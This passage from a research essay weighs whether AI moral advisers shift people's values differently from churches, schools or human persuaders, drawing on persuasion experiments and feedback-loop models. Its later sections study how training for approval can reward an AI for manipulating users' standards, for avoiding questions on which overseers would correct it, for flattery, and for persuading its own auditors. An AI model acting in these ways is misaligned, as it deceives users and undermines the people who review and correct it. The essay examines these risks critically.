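This assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows, but it may not. Qiu and colleagues mention in a footnote that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI averages its users' views and confidence instead of adding up their confidence, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold quantity is just λ2. The loop then cannot cross the threshold, however many users there are, unless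 they trust the AI more than they trust themselves. In this model, size is dangerous only if the AI becomes more confident as more people tell it the same thing. Training on feedback from millions of people might have that effect, but it is not obvious that it does.

Centralization could also make an error harder to notice. If two towns have little contact, gossip within each may entrench different beliefs about what a doctor owes a patient's sister, and a nurse who moves between them will discover the difference. If both towns use the same AI adviser, she will hear the same view in both and have less reason to question it.

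The model also depends on the assumption that there is a true value and that people keep measuring it independently. A nurse who sees what relatives do after a warning has something like a measurement of how well warnings work, but it is much less clear what would count as measuring how much a patient's privacy matters. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths could still use the model to describe a group that has stopped responding to experience, but could not call the group's belief false. Qiu and colleagues suggest that where there is no objective truth, a population might instead converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery.

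*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion, using a model in which people average one another's views. Everyone eventually agrees, without anyone's confidence soaring, but the consensus can give some people's information too much weight. Suppose that 80 per cent of doctors work in cities and 20 per cent in villages, that all start with equally good information, and that doctors are four times as likely to be in contact with any given colleague of their own kind as with one of the other kind. The city doctors' information should get 80 per cent of the weight. In the model it gets about 89 per cent even without AI, because the city doctors hear mostly from each other. An AI that takes more than about 94 per cent of its training weight from city doctors will make this distortion worse, while one that gives the village doctors extra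 weight can reduce it in some circumstances.

Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one global AI with several local ones. Each local AI learns about a topic from the people with first-hand information on it, who also rely on that AI most. Local AIs improve learning on every topic compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the same training weights cannot favour the city doctors on city medicine and the village doctors on village medicine.

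This gives critics of centralization a better argument than the lock-in theorem, because it doesn't depend on runaway confidence. But it doesn't show that one company's adviser must be worse than several companies' advisers. The global AI in the model weights people's views in the same proportions on every subject. A single adviser that gave most weight to nurses about life on the ward and to lawyers about consent forms would be more like a set of local advisers.

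### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis with a simulation, in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The initial opinions came from posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. On all four topics, opinions became less diverse and gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Views about Ginsburg were divided at first but clustered tightly around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

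The instructions probably contributed to this result. They described the authority as having expertise in the topic, though its opinions came from the group, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. Describing the authority as an expert is a fair way to represent a user who trusts an AI too much, but requiring a stance makes it hard to tell whether the feedback loop or the experimenters drove people to an extreme.

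It is also doubtful whether language models change their minds as people do. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They then had six language models imitate each person. None of the models could reproduce people's initial views, or their changes of mind when it started from views it had generated. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic views. The lock-in simulation begins with real Reddit opinions, but after the first round each update starts from something a model wrote.

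Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions a study in which networks of participants revised stories. Networks made up only of AI systems lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better. Another study found preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarized in their opinions. This could be good news, but it could also mean that a group has locked into a single opinion.

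Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year, on a website other than ChatGPT's own. They used language models to extract the concepts in the conversations and pick out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then scored how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, from 0 if the concepts were identical to 1 if they were all unrelated.

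If the feedback loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of concepts about values did fall among people using GPT-4, but it rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different kinds of task, but they do not think this explains the difference in concepts about values. The opposite trends make it hard to claim that using a chatbot generally narrows what people say about morality.

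Qiu and colleagues found more support when they looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If each version was trained on more recent human data, the loop should tighten at each switch, and the trend in diversity should bend downwards. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could examine. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the new version caused it. But something else could have happened at about the same time, and they say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

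They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, to check that the change was not just due to different people arriving. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed (p = 0.07). Even a clear result would not show that users' beliefs had become less diverse, because the study measured only what people wrote about. A user who mentions fewer moral subjects this month may be busy with one of them. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users, which would be much better evidence.

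### How many advisers there really are

In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That figure includes people who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, and it does not show how many people change their moral views because of an answer. A few companies make most of the other leading systems. The ten outside reviewers might well have used three or four different products between them. How many independent opinions that gives the hospital group depends on how alike the products are.

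Even one model may not give everyone the same answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models from five families on moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and their judgments varied considerably with the language. For one set of cases, the models' answers were compared with those of native speakers of each language. The match was best in English, with a score of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' Hindi answers differed from their English ones, but they also often differed from Hindi speakers' answers, so the models were not adapting well to local morality.

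The reasons were more uniform than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the best-performing model's explanations. In five of the six languages the most common approach was utilitarian, judging actions mainly by their consequences, while in Hindi it was duty-based. This evidence covers only one model, and an expert checked just 40 of the classifications, but it suggests that two reviewers could reach opposite answers about the sister through similar reasoning. If that reasoning gives too little weight to a promise of secrecy, their disagreement will not reveal the problem.

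Different models can also share mistakes. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) studied groups of AI models that saw one another's answers to factual questions. When most of a group started out wrong, the group usually settled on a confident wrong answer, and increasing its size from 6 to 24 members made no difference. The paper attributes this to majorities forming around shared misconceptions. In a small number of suitable cases, the majority outvoted a correct minority at least 71 per cent of the time. Groups made up of different models scored 0.60 to 0.66 on one test, while their best member scored 0.71 to 0.77. That gap alone doesn't show that the models shared errors, since weaker members could also lower a group's score. Models that share misconceptions about facts also may not share misconceptions about privacy.

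Giving everyone a separate adviser might not solve the problem either. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a society in which each person has an assistant that continually estimates their values. The estimate lags behind, so the assistant pulls its user back towards values she used to hold. In the model, people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their actual values. They can therefore fall into what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap, in which a user and her assistant agree so well that she keeps relying on it while both drift out of step with the world around them.

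In this model, an outdated value is bad because it suits present social conditions less well, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting one's society can be morally necessary. The trap can arise without a hub. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that personalizing AI systems would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. If they are right, personal advisers would preserve more disagreement between people but make each person harder to correct. The reviewers at the ten hospitals would again be worth comparing, though each might be quite stubborn.

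### Churches, schools and broadcasters

People lived with central moral authorities long before AI. England's Act of Uniformity of 1559 required churches to use one prayer book and fined people twelve pence for missing Sunday service. Clergy without a licence to preach read out official sermons, some of which taught obedience to rulers. If ten villagers from ten parishes agreed that rebellion was a sin, their agreement might have been little stronger as evidence than the sermon they had all heard. France made moral and civic instruction part of compulsory primary schooling in 1882, and the BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster until 1955.

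Some of these authorities were more centralized within their territory than any AI adviser is now. Nobody fines the panel's members for ignoring the adviser, and they can quickly switch to another company's product. A defender of parity can fairly say that someone who uses three chatbots and argues with her colleagues has more independent sources than an Elizabethan villager had.

National authorities, however, stopped at their borders. An English merchant who crossed to France found a different church with different teachings, and could learn that the doctrine he grew up with was not the only one. A popular AI adviser may have users in both countries, so it could remove some of the disagreement between societies that once helped people notice what was peculiar about their own.

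The homilies were also printed, so a critic could buy a copy and know what all the parishes were hearing. AI advice is given in millions of private conversations, and no user can tell from her own whether the adviser favors the same views in the others. But an AI adviser is easier to study than a bishop in one respect, because a researcher can ask it the same moral question a thousand times with small changes.

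Jules Ferry, the French education minister behind the 1882 law, recognized the danger of teaching morality from one centre. In an 1883 letter, he told teachers not to say anything that even one father listening in the classroom could honestly object to. An AI adviser that followed his rule would have declined to say whether doctors should tell the sister. The panel would have lost whatever the adviser could teach it about her case, but the hospital group could have learned much more from asking ten other hospitals.

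## Whether influence on moral views outruns their correction

Some critics worry that an AI adviser can spread a moral mistake faster than anyone can find and correct it. An adviser that followed Ferry's rule would rarely change anyone's moral views, but the panel's adviser takes sides, and five of the nine members changed their minds within a year.

Whether an AI adviser's influence on moral views outruns their correction depends on how quickly it can change people's minds and whether the change lasts until an outsider discovers that the advice was bad. An adviser that persuaded people in five minutes would do little harm if they all returned to their old views within days. Even if persuasion took ten years, it could do a great deal of harm if nobody checked the advice.

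Many experiments show that AI systems can change people's views, but few test a human adviser under the same conditions. Without that comparison, they don't show that AI advice is worse than other advice, since a priest or a colleague might have persuaded just as many people in the same time.

### Advice about moral dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It answered yes to some versions of the question and no to others. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking for their own judgment of a trolley case. They analysed the replies of the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

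In the footbridge case, 63 per cent of participants thought it right to push the man when ChatGPT had recommended it, and 25 per cent when ChatGPT had recommended against it. Among other participants, who read the same texts but believed they came from a "moral advisor", the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

ChatGPT wrote all the advice, including the advice attributed to this moral adviser. The comparison therefore shows that people hardly discount moral advice when they know a machine wrote it. It did not test whether a real person would have been more persuasive.

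Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, yet the judgments participants said they would have made also followed the advice they had read. They partly discounted its influence only in the footbridge case, when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser.

ChatGPT's reasons may have persuaded them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by repeating the footbridge case with the reasons removed from some of the texts. This time 1,269 people passed the comprehension questions.

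| Named source | Reasons given? | Agreed when advised to push | Agreed when advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 73% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 77% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 82% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 81% |

Giving reasons for the advice made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that lets them escape it. On this account, chatbots are no more persuasive than other advisers, but they make advice much easier to get.

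By itself, these people's agreement with ChatGPT is almost no evidence that ChatGPT was right. If it is wrong to push the man, 73 per cent of people agreed with ChatGPT's reasoned advice when it was right and 70 per cent when it was wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. If it is right to push him, the ratio is about 0.96. For advice without reasons, the ratio is 1 either way.

Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge case because advice had strongly affected people's judgments of it before, so it may exaggerate the problem. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as expert advice did, but some decisions were harder to shift, particularly those based on negative emotions.

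Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people defer to an AI adviser or respond to its reasons, using dilemmas more ordinary than whether to push a man off a footbridge. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

In their first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice written by the language model GPT-4o. Some believed that it came from ChatGPT, and others believed that it came from Frederick Shields, who was described as having a doctorate in philosophy but had not written any of it. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT but did not follow the advice attributed to him any more closely.

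In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser about other problems. The adviser gave some of them sensible answers and others useless ones, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. Both groups then read the same advice about a dilemma, and the bad adviser was as persuasive as the good one.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. Advice without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, made answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues conclude that people look for obvious signs of trouble and defer if they find none. Most participants nevertheless said the AI had not affected their answer.

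This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will learn from an adviser's reasons. Reviewers who read this way would notice if an adviser talked about sentient laptops, but probably not if it gave slightly too little weight to a patient's privacy. However, these participants were judging a stranger's problem in a short online survey, whereas the panel's members were experienced, had real patients to think about, and debated each case with colleagues before deciding.

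### Influence without advice

An AI system can also change people's views without advising them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest one side of the argument. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

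*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics, so some of the attitudes were moral. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

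None of these experiments replaced the assistant with a person. A human co-author who kept finishing a writer's sentences with arguments for the death penalty might have as much influence, though the writer would probably notice it more easily.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared AI systems with people. Participants briefly saw groups of twelve faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants judged 53 per cent of all the groups to be more sad. An AI system trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, classifying 65 per cent as more sad.

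New participants then judged groups of faces for several hundred rounds. They saw the AI's answer only after giving their own, so they were not copying it. They called 51 per cent of the groups sad in the first block of rounds with the AI and 61 per cent in the last. Bias did not grow among other participants who did the same task but saw the answers of people who had learned from the original participants.

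Part of the difference arose because the AI's answers were more biased than the people's. To separate this from the effect of the AI label, Glickman and Sharot told one group that the AI's answers came from a person and another group that people's answers came from an AI. Bias grew in both groups, but less than when participants saw the AI's answers and knew that they came from an AI. So the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI both contributed.

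In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate and people who worked with a biased one became more biased, to about the same degree. But they thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. If people notice good influence more readily than bad, asking them how much an adviser has affected them will not reveal the influence that most needs correcting.

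These results are the best evidence that a bias can build up faster with an AI than with other people. But they concern faces and dots, where the researchers knew the right answer. It would be much harder to show that an AI had exaggerated people's bias in favour of telling the sister, because people disagree about how often a fair judge would favour telling in such cases.

### AI against expert persuaders

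*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Some talked to an AI system and others to a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

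The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
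| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 14 |

Speed gave the AI systems their advantage. They replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to short messages at human speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restricted systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

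This result partly supports the parity reply. It suggests that AI systems persuade people in much the same way as human experts do, but with more material, and that a company could remove this advantage by slowing its system down. But hardly anybody wants a slow chatbot, and the advantage matters as long as companies sell fast ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI, or ask them, so the experiments do not show whether knowing would have made a difference. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up whatever share of the partner's claims was inaccurate, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The paper also raises the possibility that an AI with bad aims could persuade the people who audit it.

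A critic of AI advice still cannot conclude that AI shapes moral views faster than ordinary sources do. The topics were policy questions rather than moral dilemmas, and every human persuader was a stranger, not a parent, teacher or friend. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

### How long a change of view lasts

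Most of these experiments took place within a single day. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed up after two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. One action was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. For four of the actions, a chatbot spent five minutes on each trying to change the person's rating. For the other four, it talked about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

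When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, among 26 people. Ratings of the other cases barely changed.

Some caution is warranted because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when their rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out this explanation. Their control cases do little to rule it out, because the average rating of those cases started close to the middle, where upward and downward movements could cancel out.

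Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that the influence went unnoticed. But a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and still like it. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI's influence may outlast human influence, citing earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions lasted no more than three days. The comparison is weak because that research used a different task and the new study tested no human persuader.

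Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for much longer and compared AI with human persuaders. 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

One conversation is therefore a poor model of the panel's year, because someone who consults an adviser every week may hear the same view again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Suppose each month of advice adds 2 points to a person's shift, and the existing shift fades by about 17 per cent a month, a rate that would reduce 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months. The shift after n months is then 2(1 − 0.83ⁿ)/(1 − 0.83).

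After three months the shift comes to about 5 points. After a year it is about 10, close to its maximum of roughly 12. If the advice then stopped, only about 1 point would remain after another year. On these assumptions, an early check catches a smaller shift, but even after a late check most of the shift would fade by itself once the advice stopped.

Nobody has shown that moral views fade like this under repeated advice, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments to find out. If the effects did not fade, the shift would reach 24 points after a year and stay there. The panel's views might well last longer than a survey participant's, because its members defended them to colleagues and told real patients what they had decided.

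### The pace of ordinary moral change

Public moral opinion usually changes slowly. In Gallup polls, support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022. That is an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year, in a case often cited as an example of very rapid change. Approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021, or about 1.4 points a year. Some of this change came from younger people replacing older ones, so individuals changed their minds even more slowly.

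AI developers work on a much shorter cycle. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the persuasion experiments also used, in February 2026. There was one version between them, so a new one came out roughly every three months. In an average three-month period, support for same-sex marriage rose by less than half a percentage point.

The 14 points from the persuasion experiments can't be compared directly with these figures, because they measure how strongly people agreed just after a conversation, whereas Gallup counts how many people hold a view. The averages also hide some rapid changes. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 40 per cent in 2009 to 53 per cent in 2011, long before people could ask a chatbot about it.

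Comparing the two paces shows why a slow drift would be hard to detect. Gallup's polls have a margin of error of about four points, so a change of 1.7 points a year takes more than two years to exceed that margin. By then, a company that released a new model every three months would have replaced the model giving advice about nine times. Even if the poll revealed a change, researchers could not tell from it which version was responsible, or whether any was.

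Ordinary moral change has some of the same problems. No poll could have shown which sermon or television programme changed people's minds about same-sex marriage. But that change took decades, so opponents had time to answer the arguments, and other countries and some American states could see what happened where it was allowed. A panel that changes its mind about the sister in a year has had little time to learn how families fare after being warned.

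### Whether correction speeds up too

A defender of the parity reply can answer that AI also makes correction faster. Krügel and colleagues collected ChatGPT's contradictory answers in December 2022 and published their criticism the following April. In a later paper, they report that ChatGPT now reliably recognizes the trolley problem and no longer takes a side on it. Churches have taken centuries to give up mistaken doctrines. If a medical school teaches a bad rule about confidentiality, somebody has to persuade its teachers one by one, whereas a developer can, in an afternoon, change the advice that millions of people receive.

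AI can also talk people out of mistakes. Landes and colleagues describe an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. An AI adviser that had wrongly persuaded people to break confidences might therefore be the quickest way to persuade them to stop.

These are good points, but somebody has to find the mistake first. The trolley problem, the most famous dilemma in moral philosophy, was one of the first things researchers tried. Krügel and colleagues point out that everyday moral dilemmas are many and subtle, so a chatbot may fail to recognize them. A slight tendency to undervalue privacy could appear in thousands of answers about sisters, employers and ex-husbands without making any single answer look foolish.

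Outsiders may not know when the advice has changed. *Playing with the dials of belief* observes that people outside the main companies know little about how AI systems are configured or how often the companies alter them. The side effects of earlier digital technologies were often discovered late, and only because outsiders investigated. Each new version must also be checked, since its moral tendencies may differ from those of the version that critics examined. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* calls for comparing versions of ChatGPT in this way.

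Developers can look for influence in the conversations themselves, whereas churches could not monitor what people said at home. *Who's in Charge?* lists signs that should lead to a closer look at a conversation, including an AI giving confident moral judgments instead of helping the user clarify her own values, or telling her what she ought to value. The panel's adviser would meet these criteria as soon as it firmly recommended telling the sister, whether or not it was right. Many people who give moral advice to their relatives would meet them too. The criteria are useful for finding conversations in which an AI may be shaping someone's values, but they cannot show that it is shaping them badly, or more than a person would.

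Correcting the adviser also does not change its users' views. A new version may give privacy its proper weight, but people who consulted the old one will keep their views until those fade or something changes them. Some of them may review the new version, and if they still hold the old view, they may mark the correction as a mistake and so train the old view back into the adviser. Speed matters most here for the panel, because five of its members changed their minds before anybody had asked whether the advice was good.

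### Telling fast learning from fast capture

The evidence sometimes justifies a quick change of mind, as when a member learns that the disease is treatable. People can also be captured slowly, as when somebody takes on the prejudices of an office where he has worked for twenty years. So researchers need evidence about what people respond to, as well as how fast they respond.

One approach is to randomly assign people opposite advice. Suppose a hundred doctors read an adviser's best case for telling the sister, and another hundred read its best case for keeping the secret. If 75 per cent of each group agree with what they read, they are agreeing with whatever the adviser says, much as Krügel's participants did. If 85 per cent accept the case for telling her and only 30 per cent accept the case for keeping the secret, their own views or judgment are also affecting their answers.

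This experiment would not show that the doctors are right. Their agreement is evidence for the adviser if they ought to tell the sister (a likelihood ratio of 85/30, or about 2.8) and against the adviser if they ought to keep the secret (30/85, or about 0.35). But the experiment would show whether they could tell the two cases apart. Giving the same arguments to other doctors through a human colleague would show whether people are better at this when the advice comes from a person.

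Another approach is to show people that a reason they were given is false. If the adviser told a member that almost all warned relatives seek treatment, and this changed her mind, she should reconsider when the nurse shows her that many do nothing. If she keeps her new view, she might have other good reasons for it, so one case would prove little. But if most people kept their new views however many of the supporting claims turned out to be false, those claims had probably not been their reasons. The writing experiments give some cause for concern, since people who learned that their assistant had been biased did not move back towards the views they would otherwise have held.

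## Whether training for approval makes an adviser unlike a tradition

In the persuasion experiments, the advice stayed the same however people reacted to it. In practice, developers also train AI advisers on such reactions. An adviser can win approval by meeting people's existing standards or by moving those standards towards its advice. Critics of the parity reply think this makes an AI adviser unlike a parent or a church, because training can reward it for changing people's standards without anyone having chosen that.

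### Two routes to a higher score

Suppose a developer compares two ways of advising the panel on ten cases like the sister's. The first leaves the members' standards alone, and they approve of the advice 70 per cent of the time, for an expected 7 approvals. In the second, the adviser argues for telling relatives. The members approve only half the time in the first case, but the argument changes their standards, and they approve 90 per cent of the time in the other nine. The expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.6 approvals.

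Training that counts the total score across all rounds will favour the second way, although nobody intends to change the members' minds. The developer may never find out that the members' standards moved, since the only visible sign is a better score. Training that scores each round alone will favour the first way, because it scores 70 per cent in the first round and the second way scores 50 per cent, so the members' standards never start to change.

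A developer can still reintroduce the total by accident. They might train two versions round by round, then choose between them by testing each on a separate group of users. After two rounds, both versions would have 70 per cent approval. After ten, the version that changes people's standards would have 86 per cent, and the developer would probably release it.

### Whose standards should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function is a rule that scores what an AI system does. Most training methods assume that a person's reward function stays fixed, but in their model the system's actions can change it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob scores being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who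 scores them at +100. If the system runs for more than two rounds and maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives in each round, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every round.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, influencing the person produces a higher total score once the system runs for long enough. For example, if the panel rejected every answer for ten rounds and then approved 90 per cent of the time, the second way of advising would be ahead from the 46th round.

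Scoring each round alone removes this incentive but leaves others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system optimised only for the next step will choose it. People also usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their standards. If the panel's members changed their minds while reading, they would approve of the second kind of advice 90 per cent of the time from the first round, so scoring rounds separately would favour it too. The footbridge experiments, in which most people agreed with whichever advice they had just read, suggest that this can happen.

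The developer could instead decide in advance whose standards count. If all advice were scored by the members' January standards, the adviser would lose marks for advice to tell the sister, even if the members had since learned something. Scoring by their December standards would leave the adviser free to change those standards. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks rewarding bad influence or is too cautious to be practical. One rule allows only policies that rank at least as high as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. This might let the adviser check the panel's facts, but not argue for telling the sister, because the January standards count against it.

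Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a case of good influence. A girl who hates her first piano lessons and later loves playing could give the same scores as Bob. The model therefore shows that training can reward an adviser for changing people's standards whether or not the change is an improvement, but it does not show that the panel's new standards are worse than its old ones.

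In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied systems that pursue a goal while still learning what it should be. In their example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and would find it easier to succeed as a banker than as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. They call a learning process riggable if the learner can push what it expects to learn in one direction. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals an answer that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable.

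In one of their computer experiments, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The learner got its highest score, by its own scoring, if it never asked, so it left the choice of career formally undecided and pursued the banker's money. An adviser with a similar incentive would benefit from steering the panel away from any question on which its members would correct the adviser.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to have the system learn what people would have told it if nobody had switched it on. The panel's adviser would then aim at whatever the members would have decided after a year without it. But Newey's objection to Bernard Williams applies here too, since it may be unclear what they would have decided, and the adviser could no longer improve on their decision. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.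 This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on reviewers, whose role is to modify the adviser while it runs.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on Carroll and colleagues' model and describes the choice between training methods as a choice about when a person's preferences should count. Systems that imitate people favour the preferences they showed early on, training on ratings favours the preferences they have after the interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever engages them at the moment. The instruction to follow a person's preferences is ambiguous until somebody decides which of these should count.

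All of this concerns what training would reward if it worked perfectly. Real training may never find the most effective way to change people's standards, so we also need evidence about what advisers learn to do in practice.

### Flattery

The best-documented result of training for approval is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. What happened to the panel seems at first to be the opposite. In January a flatterer would have told the members to keep the secret, because seven of the nine wanted to hear that.

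*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference for agreement among raters can become a strong tendency in the trained system. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time before this training, and raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correction prefer the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In a simple version of the standard mathematical model, light training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the AI model agrees 60 per cent of the time. Training five times as strong multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so it agrees 88 per cent of the time.

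The stronger training changes a model much less if it was already nearly certain to give the right answer. A model that agreed with the mistake only 1 per cent of the time would agree with it about 7 per cent of the time after the training. Models' answers are probably less settled on what a doctor owes a patient's sister than on the boiling point of water, so their moral advice may be especially easy to change.

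Shapira and colleagues tested several reward models, the programs that predict which answers raters will prefer. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's answer. For 30 to 40 per cent of these questions, answers that gave in to the user scored higher on average than corrections. For the rest, choosing high-scoring answers made flattery rarer, so training for approval often encourages honesty. They suspect, but did not test, that flattery gets worse when the same people ask the questions and rate the answers, as the panel does.

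Flattery also changes people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI system that either took their side or criticized what they had done. Those it sided with were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the AI system's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A reviewer who reacted this way would rate a flattering AI system more highly.

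Every adviser in these experiments either approved or disapproved, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In another of the experiments, whether people thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to their judgments. That supports the parity reply, since it suggests that a flattering friend does as much damage as a flattering AI. But Cheng and colleagues also found that eleven AI systems endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the systems sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

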